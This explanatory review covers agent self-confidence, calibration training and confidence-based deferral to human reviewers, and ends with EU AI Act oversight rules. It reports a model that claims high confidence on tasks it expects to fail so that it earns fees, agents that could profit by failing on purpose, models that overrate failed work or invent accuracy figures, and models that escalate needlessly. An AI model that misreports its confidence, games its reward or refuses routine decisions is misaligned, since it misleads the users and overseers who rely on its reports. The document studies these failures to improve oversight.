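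The agents' confidence fell while they worked and rose again once they had a finished solution to examine. The drop brought average confidence closer to the actual success rate but did little to distinguish successes from failures, because confidence fell by about as much in both. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average confidence was only ten percentage points from its actual success rate, but its AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

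Seeing the finished solution didn't help the models tell success from failure. The AUC was slightly higher before the work than afterwards for all three models (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), although 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference for any single model. The researchers suggest that reading a plausible solution raises a model's confidence. In one task, a model's initial estimate was 45% because the solution depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. Its estimate rose to 82% after it read a tidy solution, which then failed.

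Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates, but this can happen in two ways. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further for failed solutions than for successful ones, which suggests that they had found real problems, although the difference could be due to chance. GPT's fell by 12 points for failures and 11 for successes. A simple statistical correction would have served GPT better. It reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting instruction. (Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate, after sorting estimates into groups of similar size.)

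Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they questioned the agent doing the work. Ten models worked on 500 programming tasks and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The results may differ because an agent is less critical of its own unfinished work than a separate copy that reads it, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

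Another of their experiments tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to do each one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, but it still predicted success more than half of the time. The researchers attributed the difference to caution about losses. All the models made roughly sensible choices given their own estimates, so most of the lost profit came from estimates that were too high. The models learned the results only of contracts they accepted, so an agent that was too pessimistic would have had little chance to discover its error.

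### Newer models

Tests from autumn 2026 show that better models can still be overconfident. The summary *your agents are not time aware* describes experiments in which coding agents estimated how long their own work took. The accompanying paper, *AgentTime* (2026), also reports agents' answers when asked how well they had done on ProgramBench, which scores programs with hidden checks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 percentage points on average and gave high scores even to failed work. A reader of the summary objected that agents could have taken the question to mean "how hard did you try".

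When the researchers asked for an estimate in a separate message after the work, GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated its scores, and gave itself around 95% for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 underestimated its scores, usually by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. A user who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates would have made Opus 5's less accurate by doing the same. The models were also estimating scores, and an agent could predict its average score well without knowing how likely it is to pass every check.

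Suvarna and colleagues asked models to estimate their probability of success before starting work. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, was overconfident by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks. Two small models were overconfident by between 22 and 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

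The newest models also have trouble recognising faulty work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested them as reviewers in coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it rejected only 23% of the wrong work, along with 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong work but also 58% of the correct work, so its rejections were almost useless for telling the two apart, as were GPT-5.2-Codex's doubts when it was told to look for bugs.

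Finding the mistake is even harder. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six models to identify the first error in failed runs. On software engineering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding it in 27% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 7%.

### Reading confidence from the record

A developer can also estimate success from the record of the run without asking the agent. As a language model writes, it gives a probability to each token, a word or part of a word. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turn these probabilities into 48 measurements of a whole run. The measurements cover how certainty changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, how the run begins and ends, and how long it is. A simple formula then combines them into a chance of success,

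C = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of measurements, and the weights w and the constant b come from earlier runs with known results. The researchers could fit it with a few hundred runs. The best version, which discards the less useful measurements, compared with the agents' stated confidence as follows:

| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, from the record | AUC, stated | AUC, from the record |
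|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard exam questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest questions, calibration error fell nearly to zero, but the AUC barely improved. Most of the improvement in calibration must come from learning that the agent usually fails on these questions, which lowers all the estimates without identifying the runs that succeed.

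*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested the method again on a model that writes code. The method's AUC was 0.74 for two kinds of task and 0.66 for the third, better than a calibrated estimate from token probabilities alone. Another method, which uses the model's internal activity, did better still, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.84.

These estimates come after the run, when the result is settled unless someone goes back to fix it. They are therefore unlikely to affect the result, but they also come too late to save a failing attempt. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested standard measures of uncertainty on five models and concluded that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long tasks.

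### Training an agent to know its chances

Hathidara trained agents to state better estimates while working on a task. The main experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In each round of training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks and stated its confidence at every step. The training rewarded success and added a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², a form of the Brier score, for each stated confidence c. Hathidara tried four variants of this confidence reward.

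After training, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. As Hathidara points out, much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents.

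The agent also learned to distinguish successes from failures. Over the first three steps, its AUC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where its confidence was highest, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared its confidence between tasks and between attempts at the same task. The second comparison holds task difficulty constant, so a high AUC would mean that the agent could tell good attempts from bad ones. That AUC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, which is no clear improvement. The agent had become better at recognising hard tasks, even before it saw the result of its first action, but not at noticing that an attempt was going wrong. In a second environment, the text game TextWorld, training did raise the AUC between attempts, but only in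 the first few steps.

A success estimate that is lower for harder tasks helps a user decide whether to give a task to this agent. To decide whether to stop an attempt and start again, the user needs to know how that attempt compares with others at the same task.

### Training moves the target

In TextWorld, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2% during training. A forecast that matched the untrained agent's average would have been nearly 12 points too low after training. The agent's confidence is a forecast of how well its own policy will do, and training changes that policy. Hathidara's method deals with this by scoring the agent on fresh attempts in every round.

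Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs of the untrained model. These agents never acted on their own outputs, so what they were predicting did not change. Their confidence separated steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.85. But the runs were all by the untrained model, and a newly trained agent may act differently when it does the task itself. In two of the three environments, a predictor that used only how far the run had got and how much the agent had written did as well or better.

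This training can make other signals less reliable too. Before it, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training reduced that uncertainty roughly sixfold, and its AUC for predicting success then fell to about 0.4 in TextWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop, meaning that the model tended to be more certain of its words in runs that failed. A formula fitted to the old model's token probabilities, like the one Zhang and colleagues use, might therefore need refitting after every round of training.

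An agent rewarded for accuracy can also earn more by failing on purpose, because that makes the outcome predictable. The newspaper's AI could likewise earn more by causing a bank run.

Whether an agent gains by failing on purpose and predicting that failure depends on how much success is worth relative to accuracy. Suppose the agent's chance of success is p, success earns 1 point and the reward for accuracy has a weight of w. An agent that tries to succeed and honestly reports p then earns p + w(1 − p + p²) on average. If w is 1, this equals 1 + p², so a higher chance of success always earns more. If w is 3, an agent with a 20% chance of success earns 2.72 on average, but it could earn 3 by failing on purpose and predicting failure. Hathidara gave success and accuracy equal weight, apart from two smaller terms, and the success rate in ALFWorld stayed close to 20%.

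Even with a safe reward, an agent that acts on its own confidence can make its predictions come true. If it gives up on every task it thinks has less than a 20% chance of success, it will fail them all, and the next round of training will teach it to rate them near zero, even though some may have had a 15% chance if it had kept trying. A developer could detect this by making the agent keep working on a random sample of the tasks it would have abandoned.

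### Which claims can be checked

A baseline forecast for a fixed set-up is the easiest to test. The developer fixes the model, instructions, tools and number of attempts, then records the forecasts without showing them to anyone who could act on them, including the agent during its later steps. A reliability table over many tasks shows whether the forecasts are calibrated. Repeated attempts can also test the forecast for a single task, as in the experiment by Suvarna and colleagues. If the true chance of success is 80%, the success rate over 32 attempts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so 32 attempts can expose only a large error.

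If the agent gives a conditional forecast, such as 80% with access to the tests and 60% without, the developer has to run attempts under both conditions to check it. Assigning access at random prevents the agent from using the tests only on the tasks that suit them.

A forecast that people act on needs a second test, because comparing it with the results shows only whether it is self-consistent, and in a case like Leap every forecast would pass. The developer could test whether the number itself changes the result by altering it at random. Among 200 tasks that the agent rates at 80%, the developer could show the supervisor 80% for a random half and 70% for the rest. With success rates near 80%, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the test would detect only a large effect. To test whether the agent reacts to its own confidence,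 the developer could instead alter the number in the agent's notes.

Commitments require a different kind of check. The Tara Research Team compared each agent's final report with the record of which files it had opened. This comparison shows whether the agent kept its commitment in that run, and over many runs it lets an observer estimate the probability that the agent will do so next time. It works only for commitments to do something that leaves a trace, such as reading a file or running a test, and not for a commitment to think carefully.

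## Handing cases to people when confidence is low

A company that can't check everything an AI system does may let the system act alone when its confidence is high and hand the case to a person when it is low. Researchers call this handoff deferral. The system's stated confidence then determines how much human checking its work gets, which affects how often the work is right.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

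In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may decline to classify. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 8, and reviewers catch every error. If the system is right with probability p, acting alone costs 100(1 − p) on average. That is more than 8 whenever p is below 92%, so the system should defer below 92% and act alone above it. In general, the cutoff is

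τ = 1 − (cost of a review) / (cost of an error).

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this cutoff gives the lowest expected cost if the system's confidence is calibrated. A constant error in the confidence shifts the effective cutoff by the same amount. For example, a system that overstates its chances by five points will act alone whenever its true chances are at least 87%.

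Reviewers make mistakes too, and later research on "learning to defer" takes this into account. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the system defers when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. If a review also costs 8 and the reviewer is right 96% of the time, the cutoff falls from 92% to 88%.

### Confidence that includes the reviewers

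In these formulas, p is the chance that the system is right when it acts alone. A company may have measured something else.

Suppose an AI agent decides refund claims, and for the first year staff check every decision. Of every 1,000 claims of a common type, the agent gets 850 right. Staff correct 100 of the other 150, so 950 customers get the right refund. The developers fit the agent's confidence to these final results, so it states 95% for such claims, which is perfectly calibrated to the final results.

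The company now applies the cost rule. At 95% success, errors should cost 5 per claim, less than the 8 for a review, so the company stops the reviews. But the 95% was a forecast for the agent and staff working together. Without the reviews, success drops to 85% and errors cost 15 per claim. Keeping the reviews would have cost 13 per claim, made up of 8 for the review and 5 for the errors that staff miss.

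If the developers keep refitting the confidence to the latest final results, it will alternate between 95% and 85%, and the company will keep stopping and restoring the reviews. The forecasts for the machine and its maintenance crew alternate in the same way.

The developers could avoid this by recording what the agent decided before anyone corrected it. That is harder if staff also help the agent before it decides, for instance by answering its questions, because the record can't show what the agent would have done without the answers.

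Measuring success by how often reviewers approve the agent's decisions can be even more misleading. If 150 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch two thirds of the errors, they approve 900 decisions. If they grow careless and catch only one third, they approve 950. That puts the approval rate above 92%, and the company might stop the reviews because the reviewers are missing more errors.

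### Accuracy seen only after a review

A bank sees repayments only on the loans it makes. A system that hands cases to people often has the opposite problem, because its predictions can be checked only in the cases a person reviews.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions at several levels of confidence, where the accuracy at each level is unknown at the start. Suppose the system should defer to a person when accuracy is below 92%, and the accuracy at one level is 85%. There is about a 20% chance that the first ten reviewed answers at that level are all correct. A system that relied only on this record would estimate 100% accuracy and stop deferring at that level, so no further reviews would correct the estimate. If the first ten answers had gone unusually badly instead, it would have kept deferring, and later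 reviews would have corrected the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately cautious estimate. After n reviews at some level, of which a share h were correct, the system assumes that its accuracy is the lowest q, up to h, for which

n × kl(h, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T.

Here T is the total number of cases, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed share h is from an accuracy of q. When every answer so far has been correct, the divergence equals −ln q. With 50,000 cases, the cautious estimate is only 27% after ten correct answers in a row, and it takes 159 in a row to pass 92%.

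The method also accounts for queues. Deferring a case makes later cases wait longer, so the system adds the cost of this delay to the cost of review. If review costs 8 and the delay costs 12, the cutoff for acting alone falls from 92% to 80%. When the queue is long, the system should therefore act alone on some cases that it would otherwise defer, and when the queue is full it can't defer at all. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when reviewers were overloaded.

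The proofs assume that the experts are always right and that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once a level has passed the cutoff, the system may receive no more reviews at that level, so it would not detect if a new kind of question later made its answers worse.

### Reviewers adapt to what they receive

Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If a reviewer's accuracy falls from 96% to 86% during a shift, the cutoff in the cost rule falls from 88% to 78%, so the system should hand over fewer cases later in the shift.

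Mou and colleagues' method uses a neural network that tracks the reviewer's recent record. It did better than standard deferral on three tasks, but the reviewers were simulated, some with accuracy curves taken from real people labelling images. The system can check a reviewer's accuracy only on cases it defers to them, and otherwise carries the last known result forward. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it may not detect that they have recovered. The method lets accuracy change over time, but in practice the deferrals themselves could cause some of the fatigue.

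Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see. Bondi and colleagues studied how well people and an AI could tell whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. In earlier records, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. Choosing the better of the two for each photograph would have given 99.4%. Such calculations assume people will do as well on deferred photographs as they did working alone.

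To test this, the researchers showed participants 80 photographs that the AI had deferred. For each one, participants saw the AI's prediction, a note that the AI had deferred, both or neither. They did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on only half of them, which made its predictions useless as advice. Predictions that are right more often might do less harm.

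In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses whether to defer to a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with its own. It learns from past cases what tends to follow each choice, so it can adapt to a new cost of review without retraining. Those cases must include enough examples of each kind of presentation. A hospital that has always shown doctors the AI's prediction, for example, has no records of how they would decide without it.

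People also carry expectations about an AI system from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with accuracy that differed between tasks. Participants changed their beliefs about its accuracy only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would imply. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 90% to 70%, they would typically stop near 80%. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher after one task also started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. These beliefs were the main influence on whether participants accepted the system's answers. A reviewer who has watched an agent do well at one job may therefore check it too lightly at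 another.

### Models trained on reviewed decisions

The reviewers' decisions often become training data for the next model. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) describe a company that can't observe the right answers, such as patients' true diagnoses, and so trains each model to match what people decided with the previous model's help. Each new model therefore starts out better or worse than the last, depending on whether people improved the last model's answers or made them worse. The process settles when people no longer change the quality of the answers, and that quality may be well below the best possible.

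Suppose reviewers always move the quality of the answers halfway from the model's level to 92%. A model at 80% leads to decisions at 86%, the next model starts at 86% and leads to decisions at 89%, and the sequence approaches 92%. If the first model were at 98%, quality would fall to 95% and then 93.5%. In both cases the company would see each new model agree with the reviewers, so it couldn't tell from this agreement whether quality was rising or falling.

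Sühr and colleagues tested how people respond to a model's suggestions. They asked 1,408 participants to each solve ten knapsack problems, which means choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and gave them suggestions from models of varying quality. Participants improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, but some submitted worse answers than the model's, even though it was easy to compare the two. Paying them for better answers had no detectable effect. From these single rounds, the researchers estimated that repeatedly retraining a model on participants' answers would settle at about 92% of the maximum value, but they did not carry out the retraining.

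### Systems that gain from sounding confident

The developer of an AI agent may earn money only when users give it work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that receives a fee for every task a user delegates, even if the agent fails. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates. If a task is worth 100 and costs her 28 to do herself or 20 to delegate, delegating is the better choice only when the agent's chance of success is above 92%.

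Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when an agent reported high confidence and then failed. An agent that expected to fail could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Agents avoid exaggerating their confidence only if a failure might lose them later work.

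They then put a language model in the agent's role in 100 versions of the game and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It rarely understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98% of the tasks where its chances were good. Since the model already knew the probabilities, better calibration could not have prevented the false reports.

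In another test, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

If an error counts as a loss of 100, acting on the most confident answers would lose 13 per question when the researchers asked directly and 26 in the game. The game also made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right, and subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence report can't fix that. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the false reports in their first experiment would eliminate 68% of what an honest agent's users would gain from delegating. Users who knew exactly how the model misreported could recover less than a third of that lost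 gain.

The incentive came from the rules of a game, and a formula stood in for the user, so these figures don't show how often commercial agents overstate their confidence. But developers could create the same incentive unintentionally, for example by training an agent to increase how much people use it.

### How language models weigh escalation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models apply the cost rule sensibly. Eight models predicted human decisions from real records, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint with the hint's accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

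The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two others it was above 100%, meaning they would usually escalate even if the hint guaranteed a correct answer. Model size did not predict caution, since the larger model was more cautious in one family and less cautious in another. A threshold of 91% is suitable when an error costs 100 and a review costs 8, but it wastes reviewers' time when an error costs only four times as much as a review.

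To infer each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hints and compared how often each model escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

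The researchers then set the cost of an error at four times the cost of a review, which makes the correct cutoff 75%. The models made the right choice between acting and escalating this often:

| Conditions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62% | 65% |
| Hint and costs | 64% | 76% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to nearly 100%, even on a type of case it had not trained on. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% across a range of costs, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. Training can teach a model the rule without giving it a reliable probability to use. In the refund example,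 a model that applied the rule perfectly to the 95% would still have stopped the reviews.

### Random review of confident cases

The most direct check is to keep reviewing a random sample of the cases the system would handle alone. This is like withholding a medical score for some patients, except that the people in the sample get an extra review instead of missing out on something.

Telling a 95% success rate from an 85% one takes only 52 reviews, by an exact calculation. This assumes the usual limits of at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting the problem. If six or more errors raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate is 4.5% and the chance of detection is 81%. A common approximation gives 43 reviews, which is slightly too few because, with an alarm at five errors, the false-alarm rate is 6.2% and the chance of detection is 79%.

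A sample of 52 reviews costs 416, at 8 each. Letting the agent act alone costs the refund company 2 more per claim than reviewing, so the sample would pay for itself within 208 claims if it led the company to restore the reviews. How quickly the company collects the sample matters more than what the sample costs. If the company reviews 5% of confident claims, it needs 1,040 claims to collect the sample, and the agent will make about 148 errors on the unreviewed claims. If it reviews 20%, it needs 260 claims, with about 31 such errors. It therefore makes sense to start with a large share and reduce it later.

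The reviews in the sample have to be better than ordinary ones. If the reviewers miss a third of the errors, an error rate of 15% looks like 10%, and the chance of an alarm drops from 81% to 42%. Reviewers might catch more errors if they decide each case before they see the agent's decision, given what Bondi and colleagues found. The agent also must not know which cases are in the sample, because it might work differently on them.

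Random review is much less practical when errors are very expensive. If an error costs 10,000 and a review costs 8, the cutoff is 99.92%. To be 95% confident that a system's accuracy is above it, a company would need more than 3,700 reviews with no errors.

### Other ways to decide what people review

A system could instead state its probability of success when acting alone and when acting with a review. For the refund claims, these would be 85% and 95%. If an error costs 100, the ten-point increase is worth 10, so the company should pay 8 for the review. If the probabilities were 60% and 65%, the review would be worth only 5, and the company should let the agent act alone or refuse the task.

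Forecasting the agent's success rate with and without human review requires evidence from both conditions. The agent's decisions before correction show how well it does alone, provided it works the same way when no one is checking. The success rate with review has to be measured using current reviewers, with their current workload and screens. A system that gains from being trusted could misstate either rate, so the company should estimate both from its own records.

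A company can also widen the system's autonomy in small steps and measure the error rate after each one. Li and colleagues' procedure for approval cutoffs works this way, and it can guarantee an error rate if the company knows a limit on how strongly people react. Here, the company would also have to review some of the cases the system handles alone, or it would have no errors to count. Small steps give reviewers time to adapt and limit the damage from a bad step, but success at one task is weak evidence of success at another.

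Giving a system autonomy in small steps doesn't ensure that it will behave the same way after the last step. In the final round of the Confidence Game, a dishonest agent whose reports the user still trusts always claims high confidence, because it has no later work to lose. The language model also overstated its confidence more often when the current fee mattered more than future ones. A company should therefore keep some random reviews even after it has given a system full autonomy.

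A company can also choose which cases to review by how much an error would cost, ignoring the system's confidence. Suppose that in every 1,000 claims, 50 are large and an error on one costs 2,000, while the other 950 are small and an error costs 20. If reviewers catch every error, the company should review the large claims and leave the small ones to the agent whenever the agent's success rate is between 60% and 99.6%. The choice is the same at 85% as at 95%, so the mistake about the agent's confidence would do no harm.

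Sending cases to people based on how much harm an error would do works well when that harm varies much more from case to case than the system's accuracy does, and when someone other than the system can judge it. Otherwise, people waste time reviewing important cases that the system handles easily, and miss less important ones that it often gets wrong. A company that processes claims could combine this method with confidence scores by reviewing every large claim and using a tested score to decide which of the rest to review.

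### When the plain rule works

The cost rule needs none of these additions when deferral changes neither the right answer nor the system's chance of finding it. For example, the handwritten postcode on an envelope is the same however confident the machine reading it is, and the post office can test the machine on envelopes with known postcodes. The machine gains nothing from being trusted, and if only a few envelopes go to staff, the extra work is unlikely to tire them.

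The rule can also work despite moderate errors in confidence when few cases are close to the cutoff. If a system is right 99% of the time on most cases and 60% on the rest, a five-point error in its confidence, either way, won't change any decision at a cutoff of 92%. The refund agent's error was ten points, and its stated confidence was only three points above the cutoff.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

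Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to judge creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

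Article 14 does not generally require a person to review each decision, so it allows deferral based on confidence. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule in areas such as policing and border control.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy, and requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life. The article doesn't specify whether the declared accuracy should include human review. For a system like the refund agent, accuracy is 95% with review and 85% without it.

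Article 15 also has a rule on feedback loops, but it covers only systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A fixed model with a fixed cutoff falls outside this rule, even if its confidence was based on reviewed cases and the company then removed the reviewers. The same article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people, and this broader duty could still apply.

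Neither article applies yet, because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as those covered by Annex I. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

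Companies therefore still have little official guidance on how to show that their oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily determine whether it is. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but to find out whether reviewers notice errors, someone has to give them cases with known errors and count how many they catch.
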